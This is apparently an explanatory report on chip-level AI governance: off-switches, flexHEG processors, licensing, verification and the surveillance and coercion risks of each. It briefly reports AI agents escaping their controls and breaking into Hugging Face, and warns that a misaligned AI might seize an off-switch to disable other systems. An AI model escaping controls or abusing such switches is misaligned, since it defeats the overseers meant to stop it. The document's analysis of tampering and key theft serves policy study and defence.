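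The Draconian-measures essay raises a different problem: a regulator can't tell whether a chip is doing something dangerous without learning something about what its users are doing. Inspecting uranium doesn't require this. In large quantities, uranium that still contains its fissile part has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, but inspectors can check that a power station uses its uranium properly without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. With AI, the chips themselves are the general-purpose technology, and users' work runs on the same machines the regulator has to inspect.

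Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that enriched uranium has narrower uses than a capable model. But they use the comparison mainly to show that governments can track a scarce physical input, and it works reasonably well for that purpose. A government can count chips or check their location without knowing what they compute. The comparison is weak for controls that depend on what people do with the chips.

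The comparison with uranium supply is little help in assessing an off-switch. If a supplier refuses to sell a country more uranium, the fuel already in its reactors keeps working. But chips that need an operating licence from a foreign government will stop if that government refuses to renew it, even though the country has already bought and installed them.

### Whether a check could single out dangerous uses

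According to the Draconian-measures essay, no known technique can identify or block only the excessively risky uses while protecting the privacy and freedom of nearly everyone else. Its author spent many months looking for one and concluded that it probably doesn't exist. The essay also finds no meaningful precedent in the history of computing.

Engineers have since proposed designs that come closer. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the party under inspection keeps full records of what its chips have done. Network taps, which copy the data passing between machines, help capture the evidence. The inspector receives only signed hashes, short codes that commit the party to each record's contents without revealing them. Later the inspector picks some records at random, and the other party must put the originals into a sealed computer, which checks them and releases only an answer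 in a format both sides have agreed on. If somebody has changed a record, it will no longer match its hash.

The inspector can choose a small sample. If 1% of the records come from forbidden work, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.01% do, the sample has to be about 30,000 for the same chance. A large data centre might produce many millions of records, so even the sealed computer would look at very few of them.

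The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, describes the same design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The design's uses could include checking that a data centre runs only approved models and doesn't run them for prohibited purposes, which is close to what the Draconian-measures author thought impossible. However, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that nobody could deploy the technical tools for verification today.

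Even a working version would not fully answer the objection. Somebody has to decide which models and uses are forbidden, and a system that can search for bioweapons research can probably search for political organising too if that is added to the list. The operator must also store its customers' data in readable form for as long as the inspector might ask for it. The design only checks chips, so it would not restrain a government that can stop them by other means.

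### What governments could see under Plan A

The third objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critical essay about Plan A, also concerns privacy. According to the essay, the plan would put nearly all AI use in data centres where governments could tap the optical cables and read the traffic in plain text. The plan would also ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, so people would have to use advanced AI on computers that governments can monitor.

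Plan A does include some protection. Under a policy of zero data retention, an AI company doesn't store what its users write or what the AI answers. But the critic reports that the plan would limit how much compute could run on these terms. The limits are in H100-equivalents, units of the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Data retention | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the three caps combined |
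|---|---|---|
| None, for consumers | 100,000 | About 0.0001% |
| "Probabilistic" zero retention, which presumably leaves a record of some use | 100 million | About 0.1% |
| No promise of zero retention | 100 billion | About 99.9% |

The percentages understate how large the private share would be at first, because the middle and largest caps exceed the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The middle cap is five times that total, and the largest is about 5,000 times it, a level that only a much later and richer world would reach. But the fully private tier would have been tiny even in 2025, and the critic adds that only comparatively weak AI could run there.

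The critic is more worried that governments could drop the promise altogether. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop the United States or China from leaving the agreement, but none to stop either from reading its own citizens' conversations with AI. The two governments could keep the limits on each other and abandon zero retention without breaking anything the other cared about. A commenter under the essay asks why China would agree to Plan A when it could propose Plan A without the privacy. More generally, the commenter argues that for any plan to avoid concentrated power, there is a similar plan that gives more power to the people carrying it out, and they will prefer that one.

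Kokotajlo replies that surveillance would be worse under the other plans his group examined, except perhaps a plan to stop AI development. He says Plan A would still work fairly well with far more private compute and without the ban on open-weight models. He accepts that governments could start with Plan A and move to a more authoritarian version, but says the same is true of the other plans, and that Plan A at least leaves more companies and countries with advanced AI. His willingness to loosen the limits suggests that much of the surveillance risk comes from parts of the plan that others could change, but the commenter's objection still stands because governments would also have to want those changes.

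A milder proposal raises a smaller version of the same problem. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who both worked on Plan A, propose that AI companies record all of their computing work and publish how much goes to making AI more capable. Their example database lists the user who ran each job, along with the model and the number of chip-hours. The public would see only totals, but a government could try to obtain the company's detailed records. An appendix deals separately with compute that runs under zero retention.

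Surveillance would also make an off-switch more useful to someone who wanted to abuse it. A government that doesn't know who is running what can only stop whole sites, which harms its supporters along with its opponents. If it knew, it could try to find the sites that matter most to a particular party or company.

### A weakness the law would require

Even if a government never abused the controls, somebody else might exploit them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers chips that would examine their own computations for malicious uses of AI. He argues that requiring such chips would, at best, force manufacturers to put a security vulnerability into all advanced AI hardware and, at worst, give the government a back door for watching everything those chips did.

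Ball's example is a hack of American telephone networks. A US law required the networks to let police tap calls, and according to Ball, that access helped Chinese hackers get in. A master switch for chips might likewise be used by someone no government chose. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals or a misaligned AI might use off-switches to disable computing infrastructure.

Ball's claim fits some mechanisms better than others. He is discussing chips that inspect what their users compute, while a location check reveals little more than a signal's delay. A mandated feature can also improve security. O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypted connections between chips that could limit how many chips work together and make it harder to steal a model. But they warn that careless designs could increase government surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. The wiretap case is strongest against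 remote commands, because an attacker would want the same feature the government wants.

Ball also doubts that narrow rules stay narrow. The 2022 export controls covered a small range of chips for China, but within about two years smuggling and other workarounds had led the Biden administration to try to regulate advanced chips, large data centres and the most capable models worldwide. He accepts that the export controls may have been worthwhile, but thinks further on-chip controls would push rival countries to develop their own chips, which he regards as inevitable in the long run. At home, he expects heavy monitoring to drive some people to an underground market.

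If Ball is right, a master switch would become less powerful abroad but would still threaten people who had to use controlled chips. He does support some rules for data centres, such as faster building permits in return for strong cybersecurity. These would help protect the chips from theft without giving the government a way to shut the chips down.

### Limits proposed by supporters

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues warned that controls on compute could reduce privacy, leak trade secrets, and hurt businesses by requiring permission for work they now do freely. They also warned that companies might capture the regulator and that a government with central control over compute could suppress dissent or make bad economic decisions. The controls might also fail, because better algorithms need less compute each year, small specialised models can be dangerous, and people who lose access to chips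 will look for ways around the rules.

They recommend five principles to reduce the harm. Not all of them would do much about a master switch.

| Principle | What it could mean in practice | Effect on the power to halt chips |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale and non-AI computing | No controls on phones, laptops or games consoles | Protects people's own devices, but not the AI they use through data centres |
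| Protect privacy | A regulator might receive one bit of information, showing only whether a computation followed the rules | Little, since somebody can stop a chip without knowing what it is doing |
| Use controls only where prevention is justified | Reserve them for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards | Narrows the lawful reasons for using an off-switch |
| Review the controls often | Reconsider the thresholds and the list of controlled chips at least once a year | Could remove an outdated control, or extend it |
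| Add legal safeguards | Court review, independent inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and public reports | The most direct limit, if the government obeys its courts |

The first principle depends on a clear line between consumer and industrial computing. At the time, the US government was planning identity checks for foreign customers who rented enough compute to train a model with 10^26 operations. That much compute would have cost at least $100 million, far more than an ordinary person would spend. But the line protects people less as they come to rely on AI that runs in a company's data centre, because they would lose their AI assistants if the company's chips stopped, even if their own laptops were exempt.

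Sastry and colleagues are more cautious about off-switches than about most other mechanisms. They say remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and even then only in limited cases. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky training run before the chips will start, much as locks on nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person. This would stop any party from acting alone, but it would also let each party block the others. They think the scheme could spread power or concentrate "enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto.

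### The comparison with controlled medicines

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed to the Plan A scenario, thinks the critics exaggerate the danger. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), he compares Plan A's rules to the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these medicines and the pharmacies that buy them must register and accept inspections, and the pharmacies must also guard against theft. These rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and nobody thinks the rules have made the United States a police state.

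Alexander expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them. He guesses that chipmaking would go from about as heavily regulated as the average American industry to more regulated than about 95% of them. He first estimated a smaller move, from the 40th percentile to the 75th, but revised it after asking a chip expert and an AI model. He thinks the rules might raise chip prices by a few percent, while the cost of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year.

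Alexander makes a good case that most people would never deal with a chip inspector. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a computer that costs less doesn't contain one. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. He admits that this could change if consumer device production grew quickly, in which case governments might tax the devices or require chips that can't train AI.

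He also points out that much of the surveillance people fear already exists. OpenAI banned a user's account over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. The user later killed eight people in Canada. In January 2026, the Trump administration adopted rules that make chipmakers check their customers and their customers' customers. Few of the people who call Plan A dystopian seem to have objected. Alexander adds that Plan A would improve on the present by offering consumers zero data retention.

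This reply is strong on burden but weaker on surveillance, because Alexander mostly discusses factories and buyers, while the critic of Plan A worries about taps on what people say to AI. The medicine rules do include some surveillance, since each sale goes into a database that every doctor in the state can read. Patients put up with it partly because the database covers only one kind of purchase, whereas records of a person's conversations with AI might cover their work, health and politics. The zero-retention promise would help, but if the critic is right about the caps, it would apply in full to very little compute.

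### Whether the reply covers coercion

Alexander's list of what Plan A requires includes software that would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in data centres at any time. He says cruder kill switches might suffice until that software is ready. But his list of the ways the plan would reduce freedom includes only heavier regulation, a possible tax on consumer devices and the ban on new open-weight models, not the power to halt chips.

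The medicine comparison can't fill this gap. A regulator can close a Xanax factory, but the pills already in people's cupboards keep working, and no foreign government can disable them. Most of the economy also doesn't depend on Xanax. A country could find the paperwork for AI chips tolerable and still fear a rival that could shut them all down at once.

In the comments under the critical essay, the critic explains how this power might serve purposes unrelated to AI safety. The United States and China could each cripple the other's compute, but would lose their own by doing so. That is supposed to deter both, but the losses need not be equal. To use invented figures, suppose the two economies are the same size, and a shutdown would cut American output by 40% and Chinese output by 15%. China would be poorer, but its economy would be about 42% larger than America's. A government that cared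 mainly about its relative position might think this worthwhile, or might use the threat to win an argument over trade or Taiwan.

The critic adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear signal, since radar can detect missiles in flight, whereas a dangerous advance in AI would give no such signal and experts would probably disagree about whether one had happened. A government could then present a shutdown as a safety measure when it had another motive, and its rival would struggle to tell the difference. The critic also imagines an unstable leader using the switch for no good reason.

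If the American and Chinese off-switches also covered chips in other countries, such as India or Brazil, either power could threaten to shut those chips off, and the countries would have no switch of their own to threaten back with. The threat alone might change how they voted at the United Nations or whose weapons they bought.

Alexander agrees with the AI Futures Project that an unchecked race would pose a worse risk of concentrated power than Plan A, which would leave many companies with roughly equal AI. He says that critics who reject the plan should offer people an alternative with no drawbacks. This is a reason to compare the master switch with what would happen without it, but many companies with roughly equal AI could still all depend on the same two governments for permission to operate.

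He also concedes that "a less-idealistic government" could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it. His example is a ban on open-weight models without any duty to publish research. The same could happen with the off-switch if a government required one in every chip but never gave its rivals or its own courts a say in its use.

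## What different mechanisms let their controller do

Someone who controlled the world's AI chips might be able to stop a rival's economy or only to read a few signed records, depending on the mechanisms built into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of mechanism, including verification, rules and discretionary enforcement. Verification lets a chip's user prove something about how they have used it. Rules block certain kinds of computation on every chip. Discretionary enforcement requires an authority's approval, so the authority can choose whose chips run.

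Each mechanism would be useful in a different way to a person or government that captured it. The table separates off-switches that can target a specific victim from those that can't.

| What the mechanism does | Example | What a captor could do | What would still be out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies | A signed record of the compute behind a model | Demand more disclosure, or issue false certificates to hide cheating | Stopping a chip |
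| Enforces set rules | Chips that block training above an agreed size | Ban a type of work everywhere, or write a rule that mostly hits one country's chips | Picking out one user by name |
| Disables selectively | A separate operating licence for each chip | Stop one company or country while others carry on | Stopping chips that don't need a licence |
| Disables all chips together | One shared signature that keeps every chip running | Halt most AI computing, or threaten to | Sparing its own chips, if they carry the same lock |

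In practice, these types of mechanism can overlap. If a server must confirm that chips are in an approved country, whoever runs it could shut down a particular chip by not replying to it, even though the location rule itself doesn't single out any chip. To guard against this, Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding each chip's identity from the server, or letting chips use servers that belong to several states.

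Capture may also be fairly mundane. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip companies could use these mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service. Some customers have linked large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips to train AI, which may be cheaper than buying data-centre chips but breaks Nvidia's terms. If Nvidia could block this use remotely, a mechanism that governments wanted for safety would also protect Nvidia's prices.

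### How flexHEG works

FlexHEG, the tamper-resistant processor from the treaty proposals, could verify how a chip is used, enforce rules on its use, or disable the chip, depending on how FlexHEG's makers configure it. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure.

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the instructions and data that pass in either direction, and it signs records of what the chip has done. When thousands of chips train a model together, each processor attaches a signed record to its chip's results, showing how much computation produced them. Other processors add up these amounts. The owner can then prove that training the model took less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model's design.

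Proving that a data centre has not trained a forbidden model takes more work. The owner has to produce receipts for everything the chips did, including the time they spent idle. If the receipts account for the data centre's full capacity and none is for a forbidden training run, there was no compute left over for one.

The secure enclosure is the casing that wipes stored secrets, including the chip's signing key, if somebody tries to open it. Without that key, the chip can no longer produce convincing receipts. The enclosure could also burn out microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues would keep this self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a hacker who took over the processor could destroy chips as well as stop them.

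The designers want to publish the circuits and the code. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that outsiders could scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design. Another idea is to fit guarantee processors from three manufacturers, run the same check on each and accept the majority's answer, though this might give a single compromised processor more chance to interfere with the chip. Even with a published design, who can change a chip's rules later depends on the keys its makers load during assembly.

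David Dalrymple, who came up with flexHEG, originally wanted a more ambitious design in which the chips would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves and report nothing to anyone. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was, and permanent limits on future rules would stop governments from adding surveillance later.

Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think early versions can't achieve this. A chip can't distinguish someone looking for security flaws in software to repair them from someone looking to exploit them. Nobody could trust a new kind of casing without occasional inspections, and inspectors need a list of who has which chips. To rule out future back doors, engineers would have to define a back door precisely in code and put that definition in firmware that nobody could correct. Even then, the governments in charge might not agree to accept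 limits on themselves.

Petrie and colleagues conclude that the closest practical substitute is a chip that only verifies, with no way to force updates on its owner.

### Agreements that only verify

In a verification-based agreement, states fit flexHEG to a significant share of their AI chips and use it to show each other that they are keeping to agreed limits. The hardware doesn't prevent anyone from breaking the limits, but a state that breaks them, or stops proving that it hasn't, can expect the others to retaliate, probably by abandoning the limits too.

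Aarne and Petrie argue that this would add little to governments' power over their citizens, because users would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. But a government could still make refusal a crime, even if the hardware allowed it. Aarne and Petrie also point out that a determined state can already carry out surveillance with existing technology. Verification would make that surveillance more reliable, though, because a company under pressure could no longer hand over false records.

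Verification also works only on chips whose owners cooperate. A government could move some of its chips to a secret data centre and claim that smugglers had stolen them, which would be believable if some chips really did go missing. If every chip needed an operating licence, the government could offer to withhold licences from the missing ones, and its rivals would have less reason to worry. The rivals would want proof that nobody had secretly issued a licence, which Petrie and colleagues say is harder to provide than proof that somebody had. Still, missing chips are one of the better reasons for an off-switch, which would need to be able to target particular chips.

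A milder option is a binding commitment, in which an owner locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period and proves to others that it can't undo the lock. Two rivals could take turns locking a few more chips at a time, so neither would have to risk everything on the other's promise. Outsiders would gain no power to impose a rule.

### Agreements that enforce rules

In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves would block forbidden work, such as training a large model that hasn't passed certain safety checks. The rules would need to change as AI changed, so the process for changing them would matter as much as the rules. Aarne and Petrie describe a basic version and several ways to alter it.

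In the basic version, a few major states or groups of states act as approvers, and a guarantee processor accepts new rules only if all of them sign. This prevents any approver from rewriting the rules to harm an opponent, but it also lets any of them block a new restriction, so the rules will be only as strict as the least worried approver allows. Majority voting would remove this veto, but a majority could then pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one country.

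To keep owners from skipping new rules, each update would expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without a newer one would lock itself. If the approvers failed to agree on the next update, every chip would stop. Expiring rules are therefore also an off-switch, even if nobody meant to build one. An approver that had secretly removed the lock from its own chips could refuse to sign the next update and disable everyone else's.

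Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the approvers extend the old rules when they can't all agree on new ones. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly accept stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If an extension needed two signatures out of three, two approvers could refuse to sign until the third gave them what they wanted. A possible technical fix, though nobody has worked out the details yet, is to keep each approver's signing key inside its own flexHEG device, which would number every signature and reject any that conflicted with an earlier one.

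A baseline ruleset would make a lapse less damaging. When a chip's rules or licence expired, the chip could still do a limited range of work that is always allowed. Small groups of chips with slow outside connections could run anything, and larger groups could run models that authorities had already approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. A hospital could keep using its approved AI system during a political dispute, but nobody could use the same chips to develop a stronger one.

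Petrie and colleagues go further and suggest that most chips serving customers could run on the baseline all the time, while only developers applied for licences. Somebody who captured the licensing system could then halt AI research but not the AI services people rely on, so control of the system would be much less useful for blackmail.

Nobody could reliably fix mistakes in the baseline later. If an approved model turned out to be dangerous after years of use, no authority could withdraw its approval. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions, though engineers might add it afterwards. If so, governments could have the power to stop chips several years before users had this protection against it.

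They also consider a ratchet, which would allow the rules to become looser but never stricter. The simplest way to build one is to leave out forced updates, so that owners install only the changes that give them more freedom. No later government could add a reporting requirement or an off-switch. But nobody could make owners repair security flaws, and governments couldn't tighten the rules when they discovered a new danger.

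A ratchet would work best with rules that start very strict. After a serious AI accident, for example, governments might ban all large computing jobs on new chips except those they knew to be safe, then add exceptions over time. As algorithms improved, even the small jobs that the original rules allowed could become dangerous.

### Petrie's embedded off-switch

FlexHEG puts most of its checks in one processor. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a simpler device, mainly for stopping chips, made of thousands of small circuits scattered across each AI chip. Each circuit controls a basic operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or passing data along.

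When the chip turns on, each circuit has an allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence that works only for that number. After checking the signature, the circuit tops up its allowance and then subtracts one for each operation it permits. If the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks its operation and the chip's calculations go wrong. Because every request contains a fresh number, an owner can't save an old licence and use it again.

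Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts of the chip that they control, whereas someone attacking a computer system usually needs to find only one weak point.

Petrie and colleagues consider withheld permission the only reliable way to build any remote off-switch. An owner ultimately controls what information reaches a chip and could block a command to stop. Stolen chips could also be in an unknown place, cut off from the internet and physically shielded from signals. Blocking messages doesn't help an owner whose chips need a new licence to keep working.

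Expiring licences also make the authoriser very powerful. A country that feared abuse could disconnect its data centres and keep running chips that stop only on command, but chips with expiring licences would eventually shut down. The authoriser wouldn't need to do anything openly hostile, since a late licence can look like a technical fault. Each improvement that keeps smugglers from breaking the lock also keeps a country from restarting chips that were stopped unfairly.

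Each licence also works for only one circuit on one chip, so an authoriser could stop one data centre and leave its neighbour running. Petrie suggests that later versions might license only particular models or types of work. A regulator could then stop a dangerous training run without affecting anything else on the site, but a government that captured the system could also decide which models people could use.

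Petrie leaves open who should authorise chips, but considers how an outsider might attack the authoriser. A thief with the signing keys could issue unlimited licences and unlock every chip. Someone who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key. Licences that last for days would leave time to repair a broken connection.

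The number of signatures would make oversight difficult. If a million chips had 10,000 circuits each, and every circuit needed a new licence once a day, the authoriser would have to sign about 116,000 licences a second. Officials could set the policy, but software would have to apply it, and a hacker who changed the software might not need to steal any keys. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on how the world might build an off-switch, lists as an open question how to stop hackers or a misaligned AI from using the switch to shut down other AI systems.

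### Buterin's switch for every chip or none

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes an off-switch that would stop every industrial AI chip or none of them. Each piece of AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that needed weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures wouldn't refer to any particular device, so the same set would keep every chip running. The hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, so that the signatories couldn't secretly send them to a favoured user.

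Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI starts to look catastrophically dangerous. At the end of 2025, a cut of that size would have left the equivalent of 200,000 to 2 million H100 chips running. He would first try making companies and users legally liable for harm, and would support the ability to make such a cut only if he thought liability wasn't enough.

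Buterin thinks that militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and that governments tend to exempt them from safety laws. Shared signatures would make exempting them much harder. He also expects the weekly connection to be annoying enough to discourage anyone from putting the same lock in laptops and phones.

This design would remove much of what critics fear about a master switch. The United States couldn't stop Brazil's chips over a vote at the United Nations while leaving its own running. But any of the three bodies could halt the world's AI by refusing to sign. A country that had influence over one of the bodies and relied less on AI than its rivals could threaten a halt to win concessions.

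The equal treatment also applies only to chips with the lock. A government could order unlocked chips for its army, which would then be exempt without needing a special signature. Buterin proposes random inspections to check the hardware, but these would have to include military data centres, where governments may not want inspectors.

A switch for all chips is no use against a single smuggler or reckless company, because nobody would halt the world's AI to stop one of them. Petrie's licences could be used against either. For a rare emergency, the switch seems safer, because whoever used it would normally suffer heavy losses too. Routine enforcement requires an authority that can treat users differently, and a government would need the same power to punish its opponents.

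Buterin regards the pause as a stopgap. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today.

### Verification without an off-switch

Governments could check many limits on AI without being able to stop any chips from running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data-centre entrances as highly feasible in less than two years. Both sides would watch what went in and out so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. Existing fences and cameras would probably be enough. Inspectors might also install their own cameras inside to watch the chips.

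Cameras can show that the chips are still there but not what they are computing. To check the computation, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network taps that both sides have examined. The taps would record random samples of the data moving between servers, or even between individual chips, and inspectors would compare the samples with the work the owner had declared. Analog sensors would provide a separate check, so anyone cheating would have to evade both.

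Power use can also help reveal AI training, because it is hard to fake without altering the equipment. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. That result applies to data centres whose owners weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who disguises a training run as an ordinary job such as a weather simulation.

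How the monitoring equipment connects to the chips affects what else it could do. A tap that only receives a copy of the data can't interrupt the chip's work. Petrie and Aarne favour a more robust arrangement called an interlock, in which everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the guarantee processor. An interlock is harder to deceive, but it can also block the data. A country might accept an interlock for inspection and later discover that an update had made it possible to shut the chips off.

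Petrie and Aarne say that manufacturers may also be able to make chips already in use require occasional authorisation, by writing new firmware for them. Some chips accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, so these manufacturers already hold one of the keys that an off-switch would require. Owners could refuse to install the update unless a government forced them to. A buyer who fears a future off-switch would find a tap that physically can't block data more reassuring than a seller's promise to only monitor.

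Cryptographic proofs produced entirely by software would not need the extra equipment, but they are still "egregiously expensive" for AI, according to Ammann and Dalrymple in IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*.

Inspections take a lot of labour, can't watch a site continuously and won't find a data centre that nobody knows about, so governments would also need spies, whistleblowers and records of chip sales. Petrie and colleagues accept that such methods might make flexHEG unnecessary if the main rivals trusted each other enough to do without very secure or private checks. If inspectors caught a state cheating, the others would have to respond with sanctions or by resuming their own AI programmes. They could do either without chip-level controls, so this kind of verification gives governments better information but little new power to coerce.

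### Maturity and tamper resistance

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates each mechanism as deployable now, near-term, in need of research or speculative. Physical inspections are deployable now, and software that checks a chip's location is near-term. FlexHEG and embedded off-switches need research. No prototype exists for arrangements in which several parties must sign before a training run can start, so the survey rates them as speculative.

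The mechanisms that would give their controller the most power are generally the furthest from being ready. The main exception is the long-standing ability of cloud companies to cut off any customer who rents their chips.

Petrie and Aarne hoped that flexHEG would be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unrealistic for new hardware. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading chip designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, this process would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, so locks built into new chips could easily come too late.

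Until then, many chips would have no lock. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which supports hardware controls as one safeguard among several, predicts that older chips will run for years with limited guarantees or none. Engineers might be able to retrofit some of them. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising option is to replace the network card, which handles the data that servers exchange, with one that also acts as a guarantee processor. A retrofit would be quicker than a new chip but easier for an owner to remove or bypass.

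The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated a prototype the same month. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use in detail, which is far from a sealed processor that controls everything a chip does.

Attestation has developed faster. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that Nvidia's hardware-based protection did not yet cover several chips working together. Intel's service can now attest a group of Nvidia chips, though frontier training runs use many thousands of them.

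Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for flaws in software, which manufacturers can address with existing techniques. A well-funded criminal group could also attack the hardware. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat almost any individual chip, but doing so for thousands would be too expensive even for a state. The greater danger from a government is that it could tamper with the design or the factory to put the same hidden weakness in every chip. It could then use that weakness to escape the controls or to gain a master switch. Petrie suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

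FlexHEG's single processor is easier to protect than Petrie's scattered circuits, but an attacker who gets past its casing defeats the whole mechanism. Petrie's design avoids this problem, though Ansari doubts that each circuit is large enough to hold all the protection it needs.

Strong casings exist for smaller devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under a US government standard for protecting cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but it was unclear whether they could withstand an attack by a state. A casing for AI chips would also have to release a great deal of heat without giving an attacker a way in.

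Ansari thinks perfect protection is the wrong goal and recommends the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors rely on seals and records that show tampering. This would be enough for a mechanism that only verifies. If inspectors find a broken seal, they know they can't trust the chip's records, and other states can react. An off-switch needs much stronger protection, because a thief who disables it can keep using the chips even if an inspector later finds the damage.

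## Who would hold the power to halt chips

Today, the company that runs an AI system is usually the one that can stop it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its emergency procedures after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. Cloud firms can also cut off customers who rent their machines, but none of these companies can stop a competitor's chips.

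An off-switch in the hardware would let someone stop chips that they neither own nor run. How dangerous that is depends on who holds the keys.

| Who holds the keys | Whom they could stop | Who could prevent a stop | What capture would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip maker | Any customer whose chips have the lock | Courts or the maker's government, if they act in time | A law, a court order, a bribed employee or a successful hack |
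| One government | Its own citizens and companies, and perhaps every country that imports the chips | Its own courts and legislature | Control of the officials in charge, or theft of their keys |
| Two rivals, each licensing the other's chips | Each other | Nobody, though the victim can retaliate | Control of either government, or a bargain between the two |
| An international group that needs several approvals for a halt | Anyone, if enough members agree | Enough members refusing to agree | Control of several members at once |

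### One company or one government

Chip makers would be the simplest choice, since some already sign the firmware their chips accept. A maker also has a commercial reason to use the power sparingly, because customers who feared a shutdown would look for another supplier. But the same reason could stop it from halting the chips of a large customer that was doing something dangerous. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government against export controls on its chips.

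Even if a company held the power to halt chips, the government might soon control how it was used. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander writes that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable model in 2026 over fears about hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back once Anthropic promised more safeguards. He also says that foreign software companies always comply when Washington tells them to block American users. A government with that much influence could tell Nvidia whose licences to renew. Nvidia could go to court, but a licence might expire before the judge ruled.

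If a government holds the keys itself, its power to halt chips depends on whose chips it licenses. Aarne and Petrie describe a licence issued by the government of the place where the chip is meant to be used. Brazil would then license the chips in Brazil. The United States could not stop them, but a Brazilian president could stop those used by a newspaper or an opposition party. If Washington instead licensed every chip that American companies exported, it could stop the chips of Brazilian users, who would have no vote in American elections and little chance of help from an American court.

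Aarne and Petrie also suggest letting a chip run on a licence from any one of several major states. The chip would be disabled only if all of those states refused. A company could then get a licence from another state if its own government wanted to punish it, but a single permissive government could also keep a reckless developer's chips running.

### Two rivals

Two rival governments could share custody in several ways, and small changes in the wording would affect who could halt which chips. If every chip needed both signatures, either government could stop all the chips, including its own. If either signature were enough, the chips would stop only if both governments refused to sign. Under Plan A, China would license American chips and the United States would license Chinese ones, so each could stop the other's chips.

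The rival blocs would also have to trust the mechanism that locks the chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. A back door in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other. In their example, duplication raises the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. But either processor's maker could lock the chip by programming its processor to give a wrong answer on purpose.

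Some researchers advise against letting one bloc build the only processor in the other's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism might let the builder restrict those chips in unexpected ways. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency similarly put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards.

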